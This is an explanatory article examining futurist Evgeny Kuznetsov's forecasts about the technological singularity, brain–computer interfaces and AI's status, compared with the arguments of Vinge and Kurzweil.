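# Evgeny Kuznetsov on the technological singularity and its timing

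## Who is Evgeny Kuznetsov, and what is the technological singularity?

Evgeny Kuznetsov (born 6 August 1970 in St Petersburg) is a Russian futurist and venture investor. He began his career in political consulting and public relations, spent more than seven years at the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state fund for innovation, and now runs an investment firm. He has also represented Singularity University, an American business-education company, in Russia. Interviewers ask him how far and how fast technology will change people and societies. Many of their questions relate to the technological singularity, a supposed point at which technological change, usually through AI smarter than people, becomes so fast that people can no longer use the past to forecast the future.

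Two Americans, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, largely shaped the current idea of the technological singularity. They define the term differently, so a date predicted for one man's singularity may not apply to the other's.

### Career

The fullest biography of Kuznetsov accompanies his interview about Russia's technological lag, *Отставание для нас — это скрепа* (roughly, "Falling behind is what holds us together"; Kuznetsov, 2018). After St Petersburg State University he did political analysis and sociological research, handled campaigns in federal and regional elections, and devised his own methods for forecasting political and technological change, which the biography does not describe. In 2001 and 2002 he did strategic research at a think tank, the Centre for Strategic Research "North-West", and then moved to the public relations agency Imageland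 Edelman. In 2006 he and Simon Kordonsky set up a foundation to support science, education and medicine.

He joined RVC in 2009 to run its development and communications department, became a deputy chief executive in April 2014, and was acting head from July to December 2016. In March 2017 he announced that he was leaving. Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, a speaker page from a Russian technology conference, says he became acting head in April 2016. July is the better date, because *Igor Agamirzyan's biography*, from the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, says the previous chief executive stayed until June. The Startup Village page also says that he helped start the National Technology Initiative, a state technology programme, and led the team that wrote the 2015 *National Report on Innovations in Russia*.

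So he came to technology through campaigns, communications and state institutions, and this background shows in what he notices. By November 2020 he was general director of the investment firm Orbita Capital Partners. In Kuznetsov (2020), *Типичный русский инвестор* ("The typical Russian investor"), he looked back on his long-standing argument in Russia that if nobody could change the business climate of the whole country, the state could at least build "greenhouses" for technology companies. He now granted that Skolkovo, the innovation centre near Moscow, had shown the limits of this approach, since a company with state support may still have no way into the market.

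According to TASS's *Direct AI-human integration unlikely before mid-century*, Kuznetsov now heads the company that manages Digital Evolution Ventures, a venture fund established by the Russian state nuclear corporation Rosatom.

The name is common, and English pages spell it Evgeny, Yevgeny and Eugeny, but shared biographical details link these sources to one man. Most of them mention his posts at RVC, including Startup Village's 2023 biography, which calls him the founder of Orbita, and its 2025 biography, which calls him the founder of Digital Evolution Ventures. His Singularity University role links both biographies to the 2018 interview and to TASS. The match is weaker for *Киборги и робовладельцы* ("Cyborgs and robot-owners"), a November 2026 interview in the magazine Вокруг света. It describes him as a member of the expert council of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, which the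 other biographies don't mention, though the name, profession and subject agree.

### Singularity University

Singularity University is a company that sells executive courses, runs a business incubator and advises on innovation. It started as a non-profit and has never been an accredited university, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. Kurzweil founded it in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the space entrepreneur behind the X Prize. Diamandis had read Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and proposed the school to him over dinner, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*. The first programmes ran on a NASA site in California. When it announced the lease, NASA (2009) described a nine-week course for graduate students and shorter ones for executives, covering ten fields from biotechnology to finance. NASA then clarified that none of its staff had founded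 the school or had any financial interest in it.

Kurzweil helped found Singularity University, and its *Education for exponential times* gives the university's premise as his estimate that the next hundred years will bring 20,000 years' worth of technological change.

The school had Russian ties before Kuznetsov represented it. Skolkovo (2013) reported that it had hosted a competition each year from 2011 to 2013 whose winners went to the graduate programme, and that the school had brought a course to Skolkovo in 2012. Kuznetsov's biographies from 2018, 2023 and 2025 call him the school's "ambassador" in Russia. None of them explains what an ambassador does, and the current Startup Village page omits the role. Kuznetsov spent several years representing a school built on Kurzweil's forecast, but he told TASS that his own model of technological change was more complex than Kurzweil's.

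### Vinge's argument

Vinge presented his version at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the trigger is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways to get there: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. On that basis, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

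Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because their adaptations are tested in the real world. People can ask "what if" and test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. It could also invent a better mind, in less time than earlier advances took. Vinge credited this idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge expected it to outpace every earlier technical revolution and wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it started.

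All human forecasting rests on experience of a world in which people are the most intelligent beings. Vinge therefore concluded that forecasts would become unreliable once this was no longer true, and described the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded". He held that the singularity required superhuman intelligence. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technical progress approaching a "singularity", but Vinge thought that von Neumann meant only normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

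He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and the singularity would never happen. But he argued that if it can happen, it will, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage in business and war that anyone who banned it would only let someone else take the lead.

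The argument's only growth curve is the one for hardware, which it uses only to guess when the trigger might come. Everything it predicts after the trigger rests on the comparison with animals and people, which is suggestive but still an analogy. The argument also assumes that the speed of thinking limits progress. A faster mind gains less when the delay comes from experiments, construction or persuading people to change their habits.

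### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he bases on the history of technology as a whole, holds that each technical advance speeds up the next, so progress is exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a mechanism with three parts. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, which then arrives sooner. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it attracts more money, which increases the rate of growth itself. Any single method eventually reaches its limit, and another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

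His main evidence was a plot of the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. For technology in general he used a rougher rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is where the 20,000 years come from. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, a century holds 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) years of progress at the starting rate, or about 20,500. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. Both totals depend on a unit, the "year of progress", that nobody can measure the way they can measure a chip's speed.

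The date of 2045 rests on computing power, which people can measure. The research group AI Impacts has reconstructed the calculation from the 2005 book, in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. With the multiplication written out, it runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation, up from a little over $10¹¹ when Kurzweil wrote.
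3. That budget is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so each year will add at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶. (Kurzweil allows 10¹⁶ for one brain, and ten billion brains is a generous round number.) In the early 2030s, then, the world will add the raw computing power of one whole humanity every year.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. The same budget will add 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the human total.

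Kurzweil places the singularity at the fifth step because he considers the fourth too small a change to deserve the name. AI Impacts sees no reason why the upheaval should wait another decade or more, until machines are a billion times more powerful, if they already match all of humanity in the early 2030s. It also notes that the calculation counts the hardware made in a year rather than all the hardware in use, though this matters little if machines last only a few years. The argument has a more serious gap over software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough, and expects the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. But he never shows that this understanding will be complete by the time the hardware is ready.

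The original arithmetic also no longer yields 2045 when Kurzweil's later figures are used. Between the first step and the fifth, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold, which takes about thirty doublings. To fit them into twelve to fifteen years, it must double every five or six months. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the pace at the time as about one doubling a year, so the date depends on the pace quickening considerably, as his law predicts. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) gives a slower doubling time of about sixteen months. By its figures, a dollar buys some 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas yearly doubling over those eighteen years would have given about 260,000 times as much. At sixteen months per doubling, thirty doublings take forty years, which moves the fifth step from the 2040s to the 2070s. That growth is still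 very fast, and the later date does not rule out an earlier upheaval from better software.

Kurzweil's 2024 book nevertheless puts the singularity "around 2045", as his 2005 book did. It also keeps his separate, older forecast for human-level AI. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He told Science Friday in June 2024 that the 2029 forecast also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The philosopher Anna Sarosiek reads the book the same way in a critical review, Sarosiek (2025), *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*. She sees the two dates more as a conviction that acceleration must continue than as a projection from data. The unchanged 2045 date gives her criticism some support.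 The 2029 forecast depends much less on the thirty doublings, and their slow pace is not an argument against it.

### Two events under one name

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. Vinge, by contrast, places the singularity soon after the first superhuman intelligence. Anyone who accepted Kurzweil's 2029 forecast and Vinge's definition would therefore expect the singularity around 2030.

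In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the singularity as people merging with AI, after nanotechnology has connected the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud and multiplied human intelligence millions of times by 2045. His 2005 view was closer to Vinge's, with machines redesigning themselves until an unaided person can no longer follow. Vinge had included brain–computer interfaces (devices that pass signals between the brain and a computer) among the possible routes to the singularity, but thought the ambitious ones would be very hard to achieve. He wrote that a slow link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, but that simply putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

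Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about what anyone can know in advance. Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction. Kurzweil borrows the image of a black hole, but says that growth stays finite and that people today can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, when they will have become clever enough to keep up. One can therefore test Kurzweil's date against a curve, as above, but not Vinge's claim about the aftermath. Kuznetsov gave TASS a date of 2050–60 for a deep connection between brains and AI, which addresses the timing of Kurzweil's merger but not of Vinge's event.

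## How did he describe technological change before 2025?

Kuznetsov's fullest early account is a chapter in *Вызов 2035* ("Challenge 2035"; Agamirzyan, Belousov and colleagues, 2016), a book that RVC initiated while he was one of its deputy heads. The book mixes forecasts by managers and analysts with science-fiction stories. His chapter carries his name and RVC post, and the author of the next chapter credits him with its model. Two interviews followed, in 2018 and 2020, both mainly about Russia. In all three texts, he more or less takes fast technological change for granted and focuses on whether states, companies and elites can cope with it.

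### Valleys and belts

The chapter is about the move to a new "technological order" (уклад), a Russian term for the set of basic technologies, industries and institutions that dominates an era. The economist Dmitry Belousov, who wrote the preceding chapter, dated the fourth order from about 1900 to the 1960s (oil, the car, the assembly line) and the fifth from the early 1970s (microelectronics and telecommunications). He expected the transition in 2020–2030 to a sixth order, built on biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing together.

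Kuznetsov assumed that new technologies develop exponentially and will change the nature of society, the economy and people themselves. He gave no growth curve or other measurement for this. He listed changes he thought had already reached critical mass: robotic production, networks in place of hierarchies, renting in place of owning, longer lives, and neurotechnology that deepens communication. He also predicted that people would trade experiences, with memories stored on cartridges.

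From there he moved to politics. Governments in rich countries left companies to run their business, and companies left politics alone. But the largest companies had outgrown many national economies, and he thought this bargain now held them back, so they would become political powers themselves. The places that changed fastest would be clusters like Silicon Valley. They would attract the most talented people, become too expensive for almost everyone else and run their own security. He arranged the rest of the world around them:

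- The "silicon valleys", with 100–200 million people in 2020–2030, control the flows of money, knowledge and talent.
- A comfortable "green" belt of 1 billion makes components for the valleys and takes its culture from them.
- A "yellow" belt of 4–5 billion, made up of developing countries, supplies people, materials and parts. National governments and cultures keep it stable.
- An unstable "red" belt of 1–2 billion loses its talent and raw materials to the others.

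He put Russia on the border between yellow and red, after a thirty-year drift away from the "green" future people had dreamed of during perestroika. He expected trouble from red countries that refused the new rules, yellow governments that would not give up control, and green governments that wanted to keep their profitable valleys. At worst, these conflicts would end in war in 2025–2035.

The model works only if the valleys can keep other people out, and Kuznetsov's own list of trends makes that doubtful. In that list, technology lowers the barriers of status and wealth to education, goods and health, and draws people away from the big cities. He never reconciled the list with the model. Belousov's figures suggest a weaker version of the belts, in which poorer countries get the technology later, and in a worse form at first. By 2014 mobile phones had 6.9 billion users, or about 96 for every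 100 people, so they had spread far beyond the countries that invented them. But mobile broadband had reached only 32 in every 100 people worldwide, compared with 84 in every 100 in developed countries.

### The singularity as one scenario of three

Kuznetsov's chapter ends with three scenarios, the first titled "Singularity". In it, technology moves so fast that the valleys gain an unbeatable lead in quality of life, security and military power. National elites cannot resist, and many try to get a place inside. Conservatives in the most backward regions rebel and lose. The valleys then achieve technical immortality, technical telepathy and complete automation. Once a personality no longer depends on its body, people can join "supercommunities" of many minds. Everyone else hears only a garbled version of this, and a religion of "techno-enlightenment" grows up around it. The red belt suffers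 bombing and biological attacks that pass for natural epidemics. Kuznetsov compared the result to Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*.

Unlike Vinge, Kuznetsov did not make superhuman AI the trigger for the singularity. The joined minds are closer to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, but they exist only in the valleys, which by Kuznetsov's figures hold between 1 and 3 per cent of humanity. His "singularity" is therefore largely a gap between groups of people. He thought the people of the valleys would spend several centuries learning to live in the new condition.

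Kuznetsov did not date the scenario. The 2030 horizon mentioned elsewhere in the book comes from Belousov's summary of Vinge. The editor wrote the preface, which names the singularity as one of several competing visions of the future.

Kuznetsov rated the probability of "Singularity" as medium, because the world's readiness to govern such changes lagged "dramatically" behind the technology. He gave a high probability to the second scenario, "Inquisition". It starts the same way, but the elites of countries such as China, India, Russia and Brazil refuse to serve the valleys and put up barriers to keep talent and capital at home. They fight the older powers through wars in the red belt. Sanctions, import substitution and military spending break up the world economy, and both sides drop ethical limits on dangerous technologies. After 15–20 years of conflict and man-made disasters, they sign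 a treaty that keeps all countries at roughly the same technological level. Any country can veto research, and a control commission, named after one in the Strugatsky brothers' novels, watches over progress.

He thought the third scenario, "The Fall of Rome", was unlikely. In it, radicals take over failing states, acquire advanced weapons and attack the valleys. Progress slows by a factor of ten to a hundred, and recovery takes centuries.

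In the future he thought most likely, politics halts the acceleration, partly on purpose. Some of that future is recognisable in late 2026. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, three years before his window for war opened, and sanctions and import substitution followed. He deserves limited credit for this, since the first sanctions over Ukraine dated from 2014 and he was writing about "further" sanctions wars. A slowdown in technology is harder to find. He expected military spending to slow development in every country, including the leaders, yet AI has advanced very quickly through the years of war. No country can veto another's research, though his treaty would not be due for years. He did not explain how he arrived at "high", "medium" or "low", so the ratings cannot be scored.

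### Practices and the time they take to learn

In a March 2018 interview with Platforma, a Russian centre for social research, Kuznetsov used the word "singularity" only when naming Singularity University, and he did not use it in the 2020 interview. The surviving record therefore does not show what he meant by it in those years.

In 2018 he described how countries compete in what he called practices, which are ways of organising a large population so that people live longer and produce more. He credited the Soviet Union with one such practice, running a state like an assembly line, and claimed that its planned economy had proved efficient between 1945 and 1965. Other countries responded with better practices, such as Toyota's lean production and the mixture of welfare state and liberal democracy. He thought the two leaders in 2018 were America, with the management methods of the digital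 economy, and China, which combined central control with a developed market.

Kuznetsov argued that Russia falls behind because its elite will not give up practices that hold the elite's social world together, and that it then catches up in a rush. He said that if the rest of the world took 100 years over a cycle of modernisation, Russia slept for 70, fought for 20 and caught up in 10, though he admitted that he was simplifying heavily. Latecomers save effort because the pioneers have already made the serious mistakes. But they enter the new economy with poor social institutions, which he partly blamed for the Russian Revolution.

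He applied the same reasoning to robots. He said the world would find it "incredibly hard" to adapt to a digital economy that needs fewer workers, and that America, China and Europe had no answer to displaced labour, lost privacy or the manipulation of voters through social networks. Russians, he argued, had already found other work after losing many jobs twenty years earlier. Because Russia now had too few workers, it could automate faster than its rivals if anyone seriously tried.

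He thought central control stood in the way. In the factory of the future, thousands of small computers inside the machines would coordinate with each other, with no supercomputer in charge. He thought an economy built like this needed free enterprise and as much economic and political decentralisation as possible. China is an awkward case for that argument, because he had just named it as one of the world's two leaders for combining a market with central control.

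His most concrete evidence on how fast a technology spreads through firms and daily life concerns corporate venture funds, which large companies use to invest in start-ups. American companies set them up because they had no other way to see what new technology businesses were doing. For about ten years, he said, the funds lost all their money, and they began to change how their parent companies worked only in the tenth or even fifteenth year. In 2011 the Russian presidential administration told the big state companies to create similar funds, and practically all of them sent back excuses. He said a second attempt, in 2017, had gone better but reached few companies.

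Kuznetsov gave Samsung as another example in the November 2020 interview. Its managers had told him that their president came back from the United States about fifteen years earlier and announced that Samsung was now an innovative company. When they asked what they should do, the president said he did not know. For several years the changes were mostly cultural. The president banned ties, sent engineers to study the humanities and demanded yearly reports on what had changed. The company built its large technology centre and hired abroad only after that, and then it could compete with Apple. Kuznetsov said Russian companies were changing in the same way, but very slowly.

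Both stories are recollections without data, and one comes from the company's own managers. They suggest that an organisation may need years to use what is already available to it. Neither is a reason to think the technology itself will slow down.

### Three forecasts from 2018

The first forecast was about Russia's model of sharing out resource rent, the state's income from oil, gas and other raw materials. Kuznetsov dated this model to 1998–99 and thought it could no longer satisfy both the elite and the population. In March 2018 he predicted that in about two years the country would admit that "the old horse" was dead and look for a new one.

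The two years ended in spring 2020. That November, Kuznetsov said the country had not found a new model. State control was spreading into everything, entrepreneurs were leaving, and nobody was planning innovation policy twenty years ahead. He described a government about five years behind the world's agenda, because by the time it had designed and funded a programme, a new trend had appeared elsewhere. It also replaced its policy instruments every two or three years. The one real gain he saw was that working groups of the National Technology Initiative had learned to get regulations changed for drones, cell biotechnology and solar power. Oil and gas remained a major source of state revenue into the mid-2020s, so his date was wrong, though his diagnosis of the rent model may still prove right.

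He also predicted in 2018 that "in the coming years" the whole world would adopt programmes to robotise its armies quickly. He was right about the direction, as drones became central to the war in Ukraine and armies elsewhere have been buying them in large numbers. But he was describing fully robotic, autonomous forces, whereas people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine and infantry still hold the ground. He added that Russia could build a robot for the test range but was "physically" unable to build a million. Russia now makes small drones by the million, so he was wrong if those count as robots, but not by his own stricter standard. He thought a country needed automated factories that also made their own electronics, and Russian drones rely heavily on imported parts.

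Kuznetsov called Russia's army world-class, but by the standards of the 1990s. His last forecast was that the Russian elite would begin to wake up when it realised that the army was unfit to fight "in the next ten years". The Russian sentence can mean either that the elite would realise this within ten years or that the army would be unfit within ten years. Either way, the period ends in March 2028, so the forecast is still open.

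He expected the shock to come from analysts' reports on how other armies were changing, but it came from the battlefield in 2022, when Russian forces failed to take Kyiv. The state responded with a partial call-up and much more military production, which fits his view that Russia catches up through emergency mobilisation. He had also hoped that military danger would force out an elite he called hopelessly lazy and make room for entrepreneurs, but the state can build more drones without doing either.

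## What does he expect now, and when?

Kuznetsov's current forecasts come from two short interviews. In the first, he told the news agency TASS how his model of technological change differs from Kurzweil's. In the second, which Вокруг света published on 28 November 2026, the interviewer asked him how relevant Vinge's 1993 argument still was.

TASS dated its article 31 March but gave no year; 2025 fits best. The article mentions an interview Kurzweil had given to the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia. LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, a page that collects his talks, has a transcript of him speaking in Barcelona in March 2025. Kuznetsov's job title in the article also matches his 2025 Startup Village biography but not the 2023 one. No transcript of a lecture by Kuznetsov from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

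### A quick break and a long repair

Kuznetsov told Вокруг света that he was sceptical about "lightning" change. A technological break can be fast, he said, but society rebuilds itself more slowly. He described the process roughly as follows:

1. Several basic technologies change at once. He named food production, manufacturing, transport, communications and energy.
2. New industries appear, along with new owners of infrastructure and new ways for people to coordinate what they do.
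3. The old arrangement of society breaks.
4. Society spends a long time building new institutions around the technology.

Kuznetsov thinks the transition is already under way. He sees a new political and economic model forming and expects it to take another 10–15 years to become a settled way of producing things and governing people. He still expects the changes to be sharp and to affect basic matters such as how long people live and which work they leave to machines.

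He gives the wheel, agriculture and the internet as examples, in one sentence without details. Agriculture and the internet clearly fit the order of events he describes. Farming came thousands of years before the first states, and hundreds of millions of people were online before governments wrote serious rules for internet platforms. But the delay shrank from millennia to decades between the two, so these examples can't be used to work out that the next delay will last 10–15 years. If anything, they fit Kurzweil's view that history is speeding up.

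Kuznetsov did not explain his estimate of 10–15 years. In 2018 he had used the same figure for the time American corporate venture funds took to start changing their parent companies. If one company needs that long to absorb one new practice, the same period looks optimistic for the world's factories and governments, even allowing for the progress they have already made. He doubts that change will be sudden but still expects a new way of running economies and states by about 2041, which is fast by most historical standards.

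This answers only half of Vinge's prediction, which was that change would be extremely fast and that past experience would no longer be a guide to it. Kuznetsov has a real objection about speed, since a clever machine does not by itself rewrite laws, retrain workers or rebuild a power grid. He also argues from precedent that the logic of the changes will remain "historically familiar". Vinge would reject the precedents because people were the most intelligent beings in all of them. Kuznetsov has to assume that people and their institutions will still set the pace once machines are smarter than they are, and he did not argue for that in either interview.

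Kuznetsov describes a world with more technology than it can absorb. This is closer to the glut that Vinge expected if superhuman minds never came, but Kuznetsov thinks the world will manage in the end.

### Which dates he gives

| What he expects | When | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| A new order of production and government | In another 10–15 years, so about 2036–2041 | Вокруг света |
| Brain implants for critical medical cases | Possibly in the next decade, so by about 2035 | TASS |
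| Early signs of a deep connection between brains and AI | Possibly around 2045, Kurzweil's date | TASS |
| The deep connection itself | Not before 2050–60 | TASS |
| People find it archaic to treat an intelligent AI as property | Possibly in the 22nd century, if AI gains goals and awareness | Вокруг света |

He gave no date in either interview for AGI, for superhuman AI or for the singularity.

Kuznetsov told TASS that a deeper connection was "not possible before 2050-60, without another wave of technological innovation". This could mean that the connection needs a new wave and cannot come before 2050–60 in any case, or that a new wave might bring it forward. TASS summarised him as saying "in the middle of the century at the earliest", which supports the first reading. On that reading, he gave only an earliest date, which could be proved wrong only if the connection came sooner. The date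 would hold even if the connection never came, although he also called further integration "absolutely inevitable".

He is also closer to Kurzweil on timing than their disagreement suggests. Their dates for the merger are five to fifteen years apart, a small gap for a forecast made decades ahead. With his latest doubling time, Kurzweil's own calculation gives a date in the 2070s, well after Kuznetsov's earliest date.

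Kuznetsov's dates may even assume some acceleration. If the present technological order settles in 2036–2041 and another wave makes the deep connection possible by 2050–60, the two are roughly ten to twenty-five years apart. By Belousov's dating, the fifth order lasted about fifty years. Kuznetsov may have meant something smaller than a whole technological order by "wave", but if he did mean an order, he expects the next one to arrive much sooner than the last.

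### What Kurzweil's curve leaves out

Kuznetsov told TASS that his model was "more complex" than Kurzweil's exponential one because it allowed for the difficulty of introducing technology into society, including resistance and "cycles of adaptation". He gave no equations and did not say how strong the resistance is or how long a cycle lasts.

The objection still makes sense. Kurzweil's evidence concerns what a technology can do and what it costs, and engineers at a small number of firms can improve both. Adoption depends on many more people. Hospitals have to train surgeons, regulators have to decide what is safe, and employers have to change who does what. Doubling the speed of a chip doesn't double the speed of this work. Kurzweil's law does count the money that a useful technology attracts, but in his law adoption only pushes technology forward, whereas Kuznetsov thinks it also holds change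 back.

A small calculation shows how far capability and adoption can drift apart. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from Kuznetsov. Suppose the capability of some technology doubles every year, while the share of firms that use it after *t* years is

A(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.366t))

This is a logistic curve, the S-shape people often use to describe how a new product spreads. The 9 sets the starting share at 10%, because 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the 0.366 sets the speed. Adoption starts slowly because few firms can show the others how to use the technology, grows fastest at 50%, and slows again when few firms are left to convert. The last column adds a five-year delay between adopting the technology and reorganising the firm around it, to roughly represent the slow rebuilding that Kuznetsov describes.

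| Year | Capability | Firms using it | Firms reorganised around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 32 | 41% | 10% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 90% | 59% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 98% | 90% |

After five years the technology is 32 times as capable, but most firms do not use it and only a tenth have changed how they work. An economic forecast based on the second column alone would be years too early.

Even with these numbers, the argument could fail, because total use can explode while adoption is slow. Capability multiplied by the share of firms using it grows about 130-fold in the first five years, provided that every user always has the latest version. The rate of adoption may also change. If the rate doubled from 0.366, 90% of firms would use the technology after six years instead of twelve.

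Kuznetsov's argument therefore depends on better technology not making adoption much faster. Unlike most technologies, AI could speed up its own adoption by helping to train staff and connecting itself to a firm's old software. Firms and states also have a reason to hurry because of the competition in business and war that Vinge described. Regulators, unions and wary customers slow adoption down. Kuznetsov did not say which effect he expects to be stronger as AI improves, and his disagreement with Kurzweil depends largely on that.

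### Brain implants in 2026

Kuznetsov's mid-century date depends less on social resistance than his description of his model suggests. Most of the reasons he gave TASS for the date concern engineering. He said that digital neural networks are only partly inspired by the brain and that the two are "not very compatible in technical terms". He also called embedding the brain with electrodes "fundamentally difficult". These reasons don't depend on society being slow to adopt new things.

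Kuznetsov expects people to become much more involved with AI in the meantime, through gadgets and ordinary digital interfaces. People already cannot exist without a smartphone and a computer, he said. This makes implants harder to justify, because a healthy person would want a benefit that a phone cannot provide and that is worth brain surgery.

In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Kurzweil said at the announcement that the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that external devices slow people's access to AI. Subsense wants to do this without surgery. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would then control them inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity.

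If this approach worked, it would avoid the electrodes that Kuznetsov considers a major obstacle, and it might count as the further wave of innovation he has in mind. But it is a long way from working. Subsense has raised $27 million and is running early experiments, some on mice. The cap it showed to visitors was a non-working mock-up.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, already has implants in people. Surgeons place the device in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Software then translates the brain activity that goes with an intended movement into computer commands. This gives people who cannot use their hands another way to operate a computer, though Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it does not cure paralysis or bring back natural speech. In 2025 Neuralink reported that Bradford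 Smith, its first participant with the nerve disease ALS, could type using only brain signals.

On 31 December 2025 Musk announced "high-volume production" and an almost entirely automated operation for 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'*. The number of participants has grown much more modestly. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* reports 21 people worldwide two years after the first human implant, and Silverman reported that the company counted "30+" by late November 2026. Both figures work out to roughly one new participant a month, so the pace hardly changed in 2026.

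Kuznetsov told TASS that the masses were unlikely to adopt Neuralink's chips or any other invasive interface. The trial numbers fit that forecast but do little to support it. Regulators and study plans limit how many people can join a trial, so the count would be low even if millions of healthy people wanted an implant. Small numbers can also grow quickly, and thirty recipients in late 2026 would become ten million in about 2045 if the number doubled every year. Neuralink's growth during 2026 was slower than that, but one year of a medical trial is weak evidence about the next twenty years.

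Cochlear implants, which use electrodes to stimulate the hearing nerve, are a better guide. They have been on sale since the 1980s and took around four decades to reach about a million people. They work well, but the people who get them have hearing loss. That history supports Kuznetsov's distinction between medical and mass use. The comparison is limited, though, because people with good hearing have no reason to want a cochlear implant, while a fast link to an AI might appeal to anyone.

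His medical forecast looks more likely to come true. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, as Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to support its application to sell a device. Neuralink calls this one the first in the United States for an implantable brain–computer interface. It has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, and a good result would not guarantee approval. But ten years from the TASS interview is 2035, and an approved implant for severe paralysis looks likely by then.

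### Cyborgs, elves and the motives they keep

The interviewer from Вокруг света challenged the idea that human nature stays the same, asking Kuznetsov whether genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces could take people across a line beyond which their minds were no longer much like human ones. He answered that a cyborg's abilities would certainly differ, including memory, attention and speed of access to knowledge, but he thought basic motives might prove much more stable. He reasoned that people adapt to satisfy their needs, and once they have satisfied the basic ones, they care more about creativity, justice, recognition and meaning. A cyborg, or an "elf" who lives for 500 years, would therefore be the same kind of being, with the old motives but greater powers and more responsibility.

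In 2016 he wrote that technology would change people themselves, and imagined them joining "supercommunities" of many minds. His newer view is more conservative, and he did not mention merged minds in the 2026 interview. A 500-year-old who wants recognition is easy to imagine, but it is much less clear what a merged mind would want or whose recognition it would seek.

The historical evidence for constant motives is also weaker than it looks, because the wheel and the internet changed what people could do without acting directly on their brains. An implant could act on the brain directly, and some medical treatments already change what people want. Some patients with Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and often stop when doctors reduce the dose. Kuznetsov said only that motives "may" prove more stable, and cases like these are a good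 reason for that caution.

He admitted that nobody yet knows how people with a direct link to a computer will behave towards others. But he claimed to know from history that wider communication makes society as a whole more humane. In early cultures, he said, "human" and "fellow tribesman" often meant the same thing, and people did not regard speakers of an unintelligible language as human. Contact between peoples gradually led them to regard more outsiders as human. The internet let people see how others live and understand why they think differently, though it did not abolish hatred. He expects AI to go further by translating context, cultural codes and ways of reasoning as well as words, so a cyborg's natural circle of acquaintance could extend far beyond one language, country or culture.

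This is a hopeful reading of a mixed record. Contact between Europe, Africa and the Americas also produced the Atlantic slave trade, in which people treated others as goods despite centuries of trade and conversation. Better translation helps people deceive strangers as well as understand them, and Kuznetsov himself warned in 2018 that no major power had an answer to the manipulation of voters through social networks.

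### The status of AI

The interview's title also refers to slavery, since *робовладельцы* ("robot-owners") is one letter away from *рабовладельцы* ("slave-owners"). Kuznetsov said that as long as AI remains a tool, the question is how to keep it safe and under control, not what rights it has. This would change if AI acquired memory, its own goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to make decisions. By the 22nd century, he said, wanting to keep such a system forever as a thing might look as archaic as the ancient societies that treated some people as property.

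He did not think this required an AI uprising. He thought it more likely that people would see for themselves how much had changed, and that society would then have to redraw the line between a tool, a subject and a new kind of intelligent being. In his general account of technology, too, the machine arrives first and institutions catch up much later.

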